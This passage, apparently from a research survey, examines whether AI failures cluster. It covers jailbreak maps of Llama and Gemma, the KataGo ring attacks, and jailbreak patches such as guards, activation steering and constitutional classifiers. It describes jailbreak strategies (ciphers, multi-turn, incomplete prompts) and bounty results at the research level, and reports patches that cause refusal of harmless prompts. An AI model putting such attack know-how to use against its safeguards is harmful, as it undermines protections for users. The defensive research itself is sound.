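To say something about prompts beyond the threshold, they need two constants. If two prompts are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L × d, and after the defence they are at most K × d apart. An unsafe prompt x at a distance dist(x, Z) from the safe set Z therefore ends up within K × dist(x, Z) of a boundary prompt that did not move, and

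f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × dist(x, Z)

where τ is the threshold, here 0.5.

Munshi and colleagues estimated L as 6.75 for Llama-3-8B and K as 13.14 to 22.95 for three defences. With the smallest K, the lower bound on the score is 0.5 − 88.7 × dist(x, Z), which reaches zero at a distance of about 0.0056. With the largest K, it reaches zero at about 0.0032. Scores cannot be negative, so the bound gives no information about prompts farther than that from the safe set. One cell of the map is 0.04 wide, so the bound is informative only in a strip along the edge of each region, at most a seventh of a cell across, and even there it never guarantees a score above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues report that their experiments never violated the bound, but almost any result would have satisfied it.

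"Continuous" is also a weak condition here, because with K at 13, prompts from adjacent cells may end up half the map apart.

A stronger result guarantees that some prompts stay unsafe if

G > ℓ × (K + 1)

where ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewritten version. For Bhatt and colleagues, G is a slope, the rate at which harm rises at the edge of the safe set. Munshi and colleagues use the letter for a height, the amount by which the lowest score in a region exceeds the threshold, and give it as 0.375. The two are not interchangeable. Even taking 0.375 at face value, ℓ would have to be below about 0.027 for the defence with the smallest K, roughly a 250th of L, and they give no estimate of it. Bhatt and colleagues say themselves that if ℓ equals L, the result is empty.

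The theorem does not apply to a filter that blocks prompts, because the change from answering to blocking is discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1 and each number is its own harm score. A defence that replaces every prompt from 0.5 upwards with 0 removes every failure and changes no safe prompt. They also exclude safety training, checks on the model's output and classifiers that reject prompts from the theorem.

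On a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 66 failing cells, they calculated how many cells would still fail if a defence could jump to safe cells within a given number of steps. The count was 55 with one step, 29 with three, 3 with five and 0 with eight. They only measured distances on the grid and did not rewrite any text, but the calculation shows how much the impossibility result depends on forbidding jumps.

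### Before and after three defences

Munshi and colleagues repeated the search on Llama-3-8B behind three real defences. The cell counts below follow from their percentages.

| Defence | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Originally failing cells that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
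| Paraphrasing | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Rewriting by written principles | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 27.3% |

They emphasise the share of filled cells that fail, which hardly changed. But the strongest defence cut the number of failing cells from about 370 to 107 (71 per cent). Most of the cells that stopped failing are now empty, either because the search could no longer find prompts that belonged there or because the answers had become so harmless that the cells no longer appeared on the map. The worst score remained 1.0 under all three defences, so an attacker who needs only one success would still find one.

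### Other maps of prompts

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used MAP-Elites on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with a grid of attack strategies, text encodings and kinds of harm. The failures are strongly clustered by kind of harm, which the two axes used by Munshi and colleagues cannot show. Against Gemma 3, 83 per cent of the stored prompts about cybercrime and 80 per cent of those about misinformation worked, but only 3 per cent of those about harassment did. Against Gemma 4, only 2 per cent of the cybercrime prompts worked, but 53 per cent of the misinformation prompts still did.

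Mitra then replayed the stored prompts on the other generations. Between 1.4 and 7.9 per cent produced harmful answers, compared with 12 to 34 per cent on the generation they came from. Among the prompts replayed on Gemma 3, those from different generations produced harmful answers in mostly different cells, with an overlap of 0.20 to 0.35.

Munshi and colleagues found higher overlap between their five models, but they ran a new search on each one, so a cell shared by two models means that each has some failing prompt there, not that the same prompt works on both. Failures that are sparse within each cell would produce both this higher overlap and the low success rates of replayed prompts. However, Samvelyan and colleagues found that their prompts transferred well, so the low rates may be specific to Gemma or to Mitra's strict definition of success. In Mitra's tests, replayed prompts often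 avoided a refusal, up to 52 per cent of the time, but most of the answers were not harmful. An earlier version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success and reported a 100 per cent success rate for copyright in all four generations, but the corrected figures are 16 to 34 per cent.

A single run can also mislead. In three runs on Gemma 4, the success rate for copyright was 3, 69 and 3 per cent. When a larger judge model checked 46 answers that the original judge had labelled harmful, it gave 34 of them the same label.

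None of these maps gives the probability that a user's prompt falls in a failing region. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate that kind of probability in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, but for excessively long or repetitive answers rather than harmful ones. They fix a distribution of prompts by turning random points in a small space into strings of tokens. They then draw prompts from it, keep a fixed share with the worst results, and make small changes to those, rejecting any change that brings the result back below the cutoff for that share. If three such rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30 per cent of the final prompts exceed the threshold for failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03 per cent.

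The method needed as few as 200 answers to find severe cases, and it found them in all twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If bad prompts were isolated, small changes to one would seldom lead to a worse one, so the method's success is modest evidence of clustering, at least for this behaviour and this way of arranging prompts. But the probabilities differed greatly between prompt distributions, and Eshra and colleagues present them as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of what users will see.

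### Maps inside the model

Researchers can also arrange prompts by the model's own representations instead of along axes that people choose. Studies that do this differ on whether jailbreaks gather in one place. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted prompts from Llama-2-7B at three depths. By the middle layers, successful jailbreaks had moved towards the region of openly harmful requests, although some attempts stayed among the harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, *TERM* (2026) found the families of jailbreak spread over several regions that overlapped with harmless prompts.

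The two plots use different models and different projections. The Llama-2 plot shows the two directions along which the prompts vary most. The plot in *TERM* uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort the distances between groups. Both plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so neither can settle whether the failures are clustered or scattered.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a lightweight classifier could reliably tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the early layers. This is useful for filtering, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks form a single cluster, since a classifier can also separate several scattered groups from everything else. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) found that adversarial inputs make representations more dispersed, forming fewer and larger structures than the many small, compact ones formed by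 normal inputs.

Refusal seems to involve several related signals, so jailbreaks may not share a common mechanism of switching off the same one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. Five dimensions or eleven directions are still very few in a space with thousands of dimensions.

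*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested how well position in a model's representation space predicts harmful answers. The axis runs from the model's default persona as a helpful assistant to characters very unlike it, such as ghosts and hermits. The researchers had the model play 275 roles, noted where its first answer fell on the axis, and followed up with 440 harmful questions. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. It was a better guide to where the model is safe than to where it fails. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, but farther out, harmful and harmless characters were mixed together. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

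## The Go program that kept losing to the same kind of trick

Researchers who map a language model's failures have to choose the map's axes and rely on a judge to decide which answers are harmful. Failures in the board game Go are easier to identify, because every game has a winner and good players can usually point to the move that lost it. One strong Go program has a weakness that people recognise as a single mistake, yet the weakness has remained after several attempts to fix it.

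### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, KataGo also plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

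### The ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was then ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. One rule was enough because the researchers could say exactly which moves to forbid.

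They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker found a weakness that is much harder to remove. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and that estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

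The new attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. Other players later beat several other Go programs in the same way. The description "make it form a ring" was therefore enough for people to find new failures, even in programs that the attacker had not trained against.

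In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that rings cause trouble because the network's method of counting a group's liberties goes wrong on a loop, so that it counts the same liberties two or three times. He reported that the misjudgement often disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the other tactical features stay the same. Small rings are common in ordinary games, and the network handles them well, but large rings are so rare that learning a more complicated method would hardly improve its results in training.

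Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network by comparing ring positions with nearly identical positions in which the ring was broken. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that the failures they studied share something in the network's representation, but they made the comparison before researchers found most of the later variants of the attack.

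### Training on known positions

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from hand-made ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo at just 32 visits.

The repair worked only against that attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that further training against the defended program raised the attacker's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, and that this training used 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. The retrained attacker still used a ring, in a slightly different form. Attackers win less often as KataGo searches more, so the table gives results at two levels of search. The attacker in each row was trained to beat that row's version of KataGo or similar versions.

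| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before training on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The attackers differed in how they trained and for how long, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent does not show that KataGo became more vulnerable after May 2023.

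The last two rows show how well one repair worked against two attackers. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacker in the third row to KataGo's training. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, more oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games against the repaired version.

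This new attacker also beat older versions. At 65,536 visits, it won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, more than the attacker trained to beat that version did. So the weakness to larger rings was probably there before the repair, and training on a different kind of ring did not remove it.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. They began with an early version of the original attacker, saved before it learned to make rings, and trained it against the December 2023 version of KataGo.

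*Beyond the Board* (2024) explains the trick. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo then tries to capture a stone in return, but the superko rule forbids that move because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker gets an extra move in that area and rescues a group that had seemed lost.

KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo. A human player can avoid the loss by not offering the stones.

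The gift attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search. After Wu added its positions to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. That result covers only one fixed attacker, though. KataGo had also stopped losing to the original ring attacker before a retrained one beat it.

The gift attack shows that KataGo's failures do not all fit one human description. The ring attacks are also weaker evidence of clustering than their number suggests, because most of the attackers began as copies of programs that already made rings. Only four attackers in the two studies learned their trick without such a start, and of those, two used rings, one used early passing and one used the gift. However, every attack that worked well against deep search used a ring.

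### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair stops one variant, enough repairs might eventually stop them all. To test this, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo.

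KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because games from all previous rounds remained in its training data. But the ninth attacker won 59 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

The ninth attacker had developed its strategy over all nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. They started from the same early program that had led to the gift attack, but this time the attacker learned to make rings. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its opponent.

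The repairs also made the program weaker in ordinary play. When the original 2022 KataGo played the final version with equal search, the original won 66 per cent of the games. Tseng and colleagues had expected the program to lose some strength, since they used far more attack games in training than Wu did.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that KataGo's use of a convolutional network might be partly responsible. Such networks combine information mainly from neighbouring points, so KataGo could have learned to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

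The original attacker, which had never played against this program, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. That is a small share, but the attacker is so weak in normal play that it should hardly win at all. After retraining, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. This shows that the weakness is not confined to convolutional networks. It does not show that the new program can be beaten with little computing, because the attacker had used more than four times as much as the transformer.

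Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games and never learn that it fails on rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) provides some evidence that self-play is not the only possible cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them against the original ring attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 70 per cent of games against one of them, a purely convolutional network. Large rings may be rare in both human games and self-play.

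The attacker succeeded in only 24 per cent of games against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, so the architecture seems to affect how severe the weakness is. But this attacker had trained against KataGo and did not adapt to the new network, and KataGo itself had looked safe in tests of that kind.

### One mistake to people, many to the program

The attackers from the nine rounds all used rings, but the rings differed. One attacker put a very large group inside the ring, while others used a small one. Some added a ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing single stones. The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones. The fresh attacker led KataGo to include "bamboo joints", normally a strong way to connect stones, in its ring. It then threatened to cut one joint, and KataGo defended it when it should have captured some of the attacker's stones.

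Tseng and colleagues think a person who knows how to defend against one ring attack would almost certainly know how to defend against the others, usually by capturing the group inside the ring. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variant separately. The ninth attacker beat the final version of KataGo and every earlier version from the nine rounds, so none of the earlier repairs seem to have protected KataGo against that attacker's variant.

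However, KataGo learned to win nearly all its games against each attacker, including games not in its training data, so each repair covered many new positions. The failures seem to fall in many regions rather than at isolated points, with each region large enough for training to repair but much smaller than the human category "ring". They are scattered but easy to describe, like the failures of the program in the first section that sometimes subtracted instead of adding. But nobody knows how to put the idea of a ring into KataGo's network except through examples.

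Blocking rings with a rule, as Wang and colleagues did with early passes, would also be difficult because forming a ring is not a mistake in itself. Whether a ring is safe depends on the surrounding fight. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the relevant factors include the number of liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes (the empty points they enclose) and any ko between them.

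These details can combine in many ways. If ten features mattered and each could take three values, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of ring position. A repair that worked for 99 per cent of them would still leave about 590 unfixed, and an attacker needs only one that it can reliably produce.

### Did the defences shrink the failure set?

Tseng and colleagues emphasise that none of their defences stopped newly trained attackers. But their results suggest that the failure set became smaller, or at least harder to exploit. The original attacker won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Against KataGo after nine rounds of defence, the fresh attacker won only 4 per cent at the same number of visits. Another new attacker, trained from the original one, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. Both new attackers had stopped improving by the end of their training.

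The figure of less than 5 per cent also understates how much computing the attack used relative to the defence. It compares the fresh attacker's computing with all the computing behind the final KataGo, about 77 per cent of which went into learning Go before the nine rounds began. Tseng and colleagues measure computing in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day.

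| Training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo before the nine rounds | 21,681 |
| KataGo during the nine rounds | 282 |
| Original attacker and the next eight, used to train KataGo | 6,332 |
| Fresh attacker | 1,401 |

Training the fresh attacker therefore took about five times as much compute as KataGo's own training during the nine rounds. The whole defence, including the attackers KataGo trained against, took 6,614 GPU-days, and the fresh attacker took about a fifth of that. Most of the defence's compute went into finding attacks to learn from, while learning to resist a known attack took little. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers could find them with less compute.

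There are two reasons to be cautious about the fresh attacker's poor results at 4,096 visits. First, an attacker that has stopped improving may not have reached its limit. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Second, the ninth attacker's 42 per cent at 65,536 visits shows that the fresh attacker missed failures that remained at high search.

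Tseng and colleagues saw another possible sign that the set of failures had shrunk. The attacker trained against the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, as if few others still worked. But the attacker with the larger ring needed only 293 GPU-days of retraining to beat the May 2024 version, compared with 1,098 for the earlier one. The researchers think the earlier attacker may have settled on a narrow strategy by chance. If so, its repeated shape is weak evidence that the defence had blocked other shapes.

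### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects KataGo to keep misjudging some positions that combine a large ring with an unusual fight.

Later in 2026, the KataGo project released new networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but does not mention rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to rings, so the new architecture is not by itself a reason to think the weakness has gone. A convincing test would train new attackers against the new networks, with KataGo searching deeply.

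## Patching jailbreaks: how far one repair reaches

Patching a jailbreak also helps test whether a model's failures are clustered or scattered. If they are clustered, a patch built from a few examples should stop many others and do little harm elsewhere. If they are scattered, the patch will stop little beyond those examples unless it also blocks many harmless prompts. Training KataGo on known attacks stopped the attacker it was meant for in nearly every game but gave little protection against the next one. Patches for language models have reached further in some tests and less far in others.

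### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, obtained the most encouraging result. They tested how much of a class of jailbreaks a developer could block after seeing one example. They placed a guard in front of three language models, including GPT-4o. The guard was a separate model that read each prompt and blocked it if it looked dangerous. They attacked the guarded models with six known strategies, such as writing a request in cipher or working up to it over several turns.

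A guard can't learn much from one example, so another language model summarised each strategy and wrote 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues used the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts to build five kinds of patch.

| Patch | How it works | Effect on altered versions of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that contain typical strings of characters | Much weaker than on the original strategies |
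| Embedding classifier | Separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts by their position in another model's representation | Much weaker |
| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to the prompt | Somewhat weaker |
| Added text | Appends a text to the prompt that neutralises known attacks | Sometimes stronger |
| Retrained guard | Trains the guard on the jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Weaker, but the best of the five |

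The retrained guard reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same six strategies, and more than 15-fold for altered versions of those strategies, such as a different cipher. The harmful requests in the tests were different from those in the examples.

Comparing the patches helps to show in which space these attacks cluster. Text patterns match only wording, yet with one example per strategy they cut the success of same-strategy attacks more than 15-fold, so each strategy evidently leaves recognisable strings in its prompts. The text patterns lost much more of their effect than the retrained guard did on the altered versions, which contain different strings. This suggests that the original and altered attacks remain similar in the guard's representation despite their different wording.

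When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on the original examples alone, repeated many times, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original and altered strategies. With all the imitations, about 1.3 per cent did. If both kinds of attack worked equally often before the patch, the published reductions imply a starting rate of about 38 per cent. In that case, the original examples alone would have stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks, and adding the imitations would have stopped about nine-tenths of the rest.

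All five patches made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat conversations. The increase was smallest for the retrained guard, whose threshold the researchers had adjusted to keep refusals near their original level. But this test was easy for the guard, which had trained on harmless prompts from the same source. Ordinary conversations also rarely resemble jailbreaks, so the test is a poor measure of how often the patched systems refuse harmless prompts that do.

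### Attacks chosen before the patch

Peng and colleagues devised the altered attacks in advance, and nobody searched for attacks that still worked on the patched guard. The 15-fold drop in the failure rate therefore applies to a fixed set of attacks and doesn't show how many others remain. KataGo also passed a test of this kind against the original ring attacker, then lost to a retrained version of that attacker. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the rapid response works may design new strategies around it.

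A quick patch also helps only if the developer notices the first successful attack. The study assumes that developers can recognise a jailbreak after the model has answered and respond before the attacker does serious harm. That is more plausible when the attacker needs many answers over several weeks than when a single answer is enough.

### Steering as a patch

A patch can also act on the model's internal representation instead of its input. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested such patches, particularly on the harmless prompts closest to each failure.

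The researchers gave 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections to eight open models and collected 122,512 answers. An automatic classifier picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model ranked these by how harmful they were. People checked the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.

For each failure, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the original prompt: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless neighbours. Five kept the form of the original request but asked for something harmless, and five used its dangerous words in a harmless question. A precise patch would make the patched model refuse the original prompt and its 19 variants while still answering all ten neighbours.

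Before any patch, the four models in the main experiment refused only 18 to 40 per cent of the original prompts and their variants, so most small changes to a failing prompt produced another prompt that the model did not refuse. These failures therefore seem to cluster among similarly worded prompts. However, Canesse and colleagues had selected the clearest failures. The rarer failures that Angell and colleagues measured varied far more from one wording to the next.

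The patches use activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's representation while it is producing an answer. In the simplest version, the representation h at a layer becomes

h + αr

where r is a direction associated with refusing and α sets the strength. The simplest of the four methods, AST, adds the same amount for every prompt. CAST adds it only when the representation resembles those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength to each prompt and uses a second direction to counteract refusal on harmless ones. AlphaSteer calculates the addition from the prompt's own representation, using a matrix designed to give almost nothing for harmless prompts.

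Each of these methods repairs many failures at once. Canesse and colleagues built one patch per model, in most cases from more than a thousand prompts, and tested it on prompts outside that set. The experiment shows whether a developer can cover the failures without also covering similar harmless prompts. Unlike *Rapid Response*, it can't show how far a repair built from a single example reaches.

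### Seventeen correct refusals and seven wrong ones

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The last column is its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
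| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |

Each failure comes with 20 harmful prompts, including the original, and 10 harmless ones. Without a patch, the model refused about 4 of the 20 harmful prompts and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. With AST, it refused about 17 of the 20 harmful prompts, but also about 7 of the 10 harmless ones. The patch had mostly made the model more likely to refuse similar prompts, whether harmful or not, which a developer who looked only at the harmful prompts would miss.

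AST's high score on harmful prompts is therefore poor evidence that the failures are clustered, since a model that refused every prompt would score 100 per cent. AdaSteer's result is better evidence, because AdaSteer stopped about as many harmful prompts as AST while the model still answered almost nine of the ten harmless neighbours. So the two kinds of prompt must be at least partly separable in Gemma's representation.

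How separable harmful prompts and their harmless neighbours look depends on both the model and the method. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1 to 92.5 per cent and lowered answers to harmless neighbours only from 98.6 to 94.2 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, every patch lowered answers to harmless neighbours by at least 23 percentage points. The methods ranked differently on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, where AST preserved answers to 94.5 per cent of harmless neighbours but stopped only 62.5 per cent of harmful prompts, while AlphaSteer preserved 74.8 per cent and stopped 79.7 per cent. A poor result for one patch therefore doesn't prove that no precise patch exists.

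The wrong refusals also show what triggers the patches. With AlphaSteer, the harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused were mainly those with the same form as a dangerous request. With CAST, Gemma more often refused harmless prompts that used the same words as a dangerous request. Neither form nor vocabulary makes a request dangerous, so both patches covered a region that only partly matches what people would describe as dangerous requests.

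### Damage that an exam misses

Developers often run a general exam before and after a patch to check that it has not harmed the model. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent. With CAST on Gemma, the MMLU score fell by half a point and the share of neighbours answered fell by 22 points. Few exam questions resemble a jailbreak, so CAST probably did not affect most of them.

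A patch can also do more damage far from the failures than near them. On Mistral-7B, AdaSteer lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered only from 99.2 to 96.0 per cent, but it cut the model's exam score by nearly 12 points. AlphaSteer had a similar effect on Gemma. Developers therefore need to test a patch both near the failures and far from them.

An automatic classifier decided which answers counted as refusals, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6 per cent of a sample of 202. When Canesse and colleagues repeated the test with neighbours written by a different language model, the order of the methods, averaged over the four models, stayed the same. These checks make it unlikely that the large losses come from faulty scoring.

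### Failures that recur across models

The 400 failures come from 309 different prompts. Of these, 241 appear for only one model and 68 for two or more, mostly for exactly two. If each model's 50 prompts were a random draw from the original pool, we would expect only about five to appear for more than one model. The models therefore share far more failures than chance would produce, but a patch list made for one model would still miss most of the prompts on another model's list.

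Both counts depend on how the top 50 were ranked. A prompt may fail on several models but make the top 50 for only one, so the 241 are not all failures of a single model. The ranking also favours the most harmful answers, and some requests would rank near the top for any model that answered them. The kinds of harm differed between models. Cybercrime made up 58 per cent of the failures for Llama-3.1-8B, while weapons made up 54 per cent for a larger Gemma model. Developers would therefore do better to collect failures from their own model than to rely on a public list.

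### When training on some prompts does not help with others

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tried this for harmful requests that break off mid-sentence. The models they tested answered these more often than complete harmful requests. The researchers divided the incomplete prompts into nine categories by how the unfinished part begins, though a person would see all nine as versions of one trick.

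In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 incomplete prompts of three types, each paired with an immediate refusal, and then tested it on prompts of every type. The model improved clearly on one of the three types it was trained on and hardly changed on the other two. Among the types it had not seen, it improved on one and became slightly more vulnerable to most of the others. It improved more on complete harmful requests than on incomplete ones, even though all its training prompts were incomplete.

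The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse earlier, but it also made harmful answers more frequent and lowered the quality of the model's text. The researchers think this happened because the model normally handles such prompts by reinterpreting them in a harmless way, and training it to give a stock refusal interfered with that.

These results differ from those of *Rapid Response*, where one example of a strategy protected against altered versions of it, perhaps because the two repairs were different. Peng and colleagues trained a separate guard, which only has to decide whether to block a prompt. Kim, Park and Choi trained the model that writes the answer, which has to stop in the middle of a sentence that it would normally complete. They suggest that the model learned to recognise distinctive phrases but could not rely on phrases that are common in harmless text.

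The experiment may also understate how well such training carries over. The training prompts used an instruction format, while the main tests of untrained models used plain text without the usual chat formatting. Adding that formatting cut the share of Llama's answers with some harmful content from 33 to 17 per cent for complete requests and from 58 to 18 per cent for incomplete ones. The researchers also counted any answer with a harm score above zero as a success, so small changes in mildly harmful answers could shift the results.

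### Filters built from written rules

The patches described so far began with known jailbreaks. A developer can instead describe the kind of help a model must never give and train a filter to recognise it, whatever trick the attacker uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two rounds of work on such filters.

In the first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. It allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They trained one filter on prompts and another on answers. These filters block an exchange instead of rewriting the prompt, so the theorem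 on continuous defences does not apply to them.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. By a stricter standard of detail, the best attempt got answers to six.

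That early version, however, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and stopped over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were directed at the early version, so they don't show that a filter can withstand such attacks while letting nearly all harmless prompts through.

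*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on both. It compares four systems and counts broad jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | Broad jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
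| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the model, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are now too low for false alarms to explain the protection. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless prompts blocked is probably even lower. The last system also used 3.5 per cent as much computation as the first.

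The improvement in protection is less certain, because it depends on very few broad jailbreaks. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts on the fourth would have produced one or two, so finding one is no evidence that the fourth system is stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. That difference is more likely to be real, although the questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also changed.

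Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and they took 27 hours each on average. Only one got the second system to do so, after 100 hours. Participants found no such universal jailbreaks for the last two systems, although they spent about 1,736 hours on the final one. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result of zero for that system did not mean that none existed.

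### What one flat boundary catches

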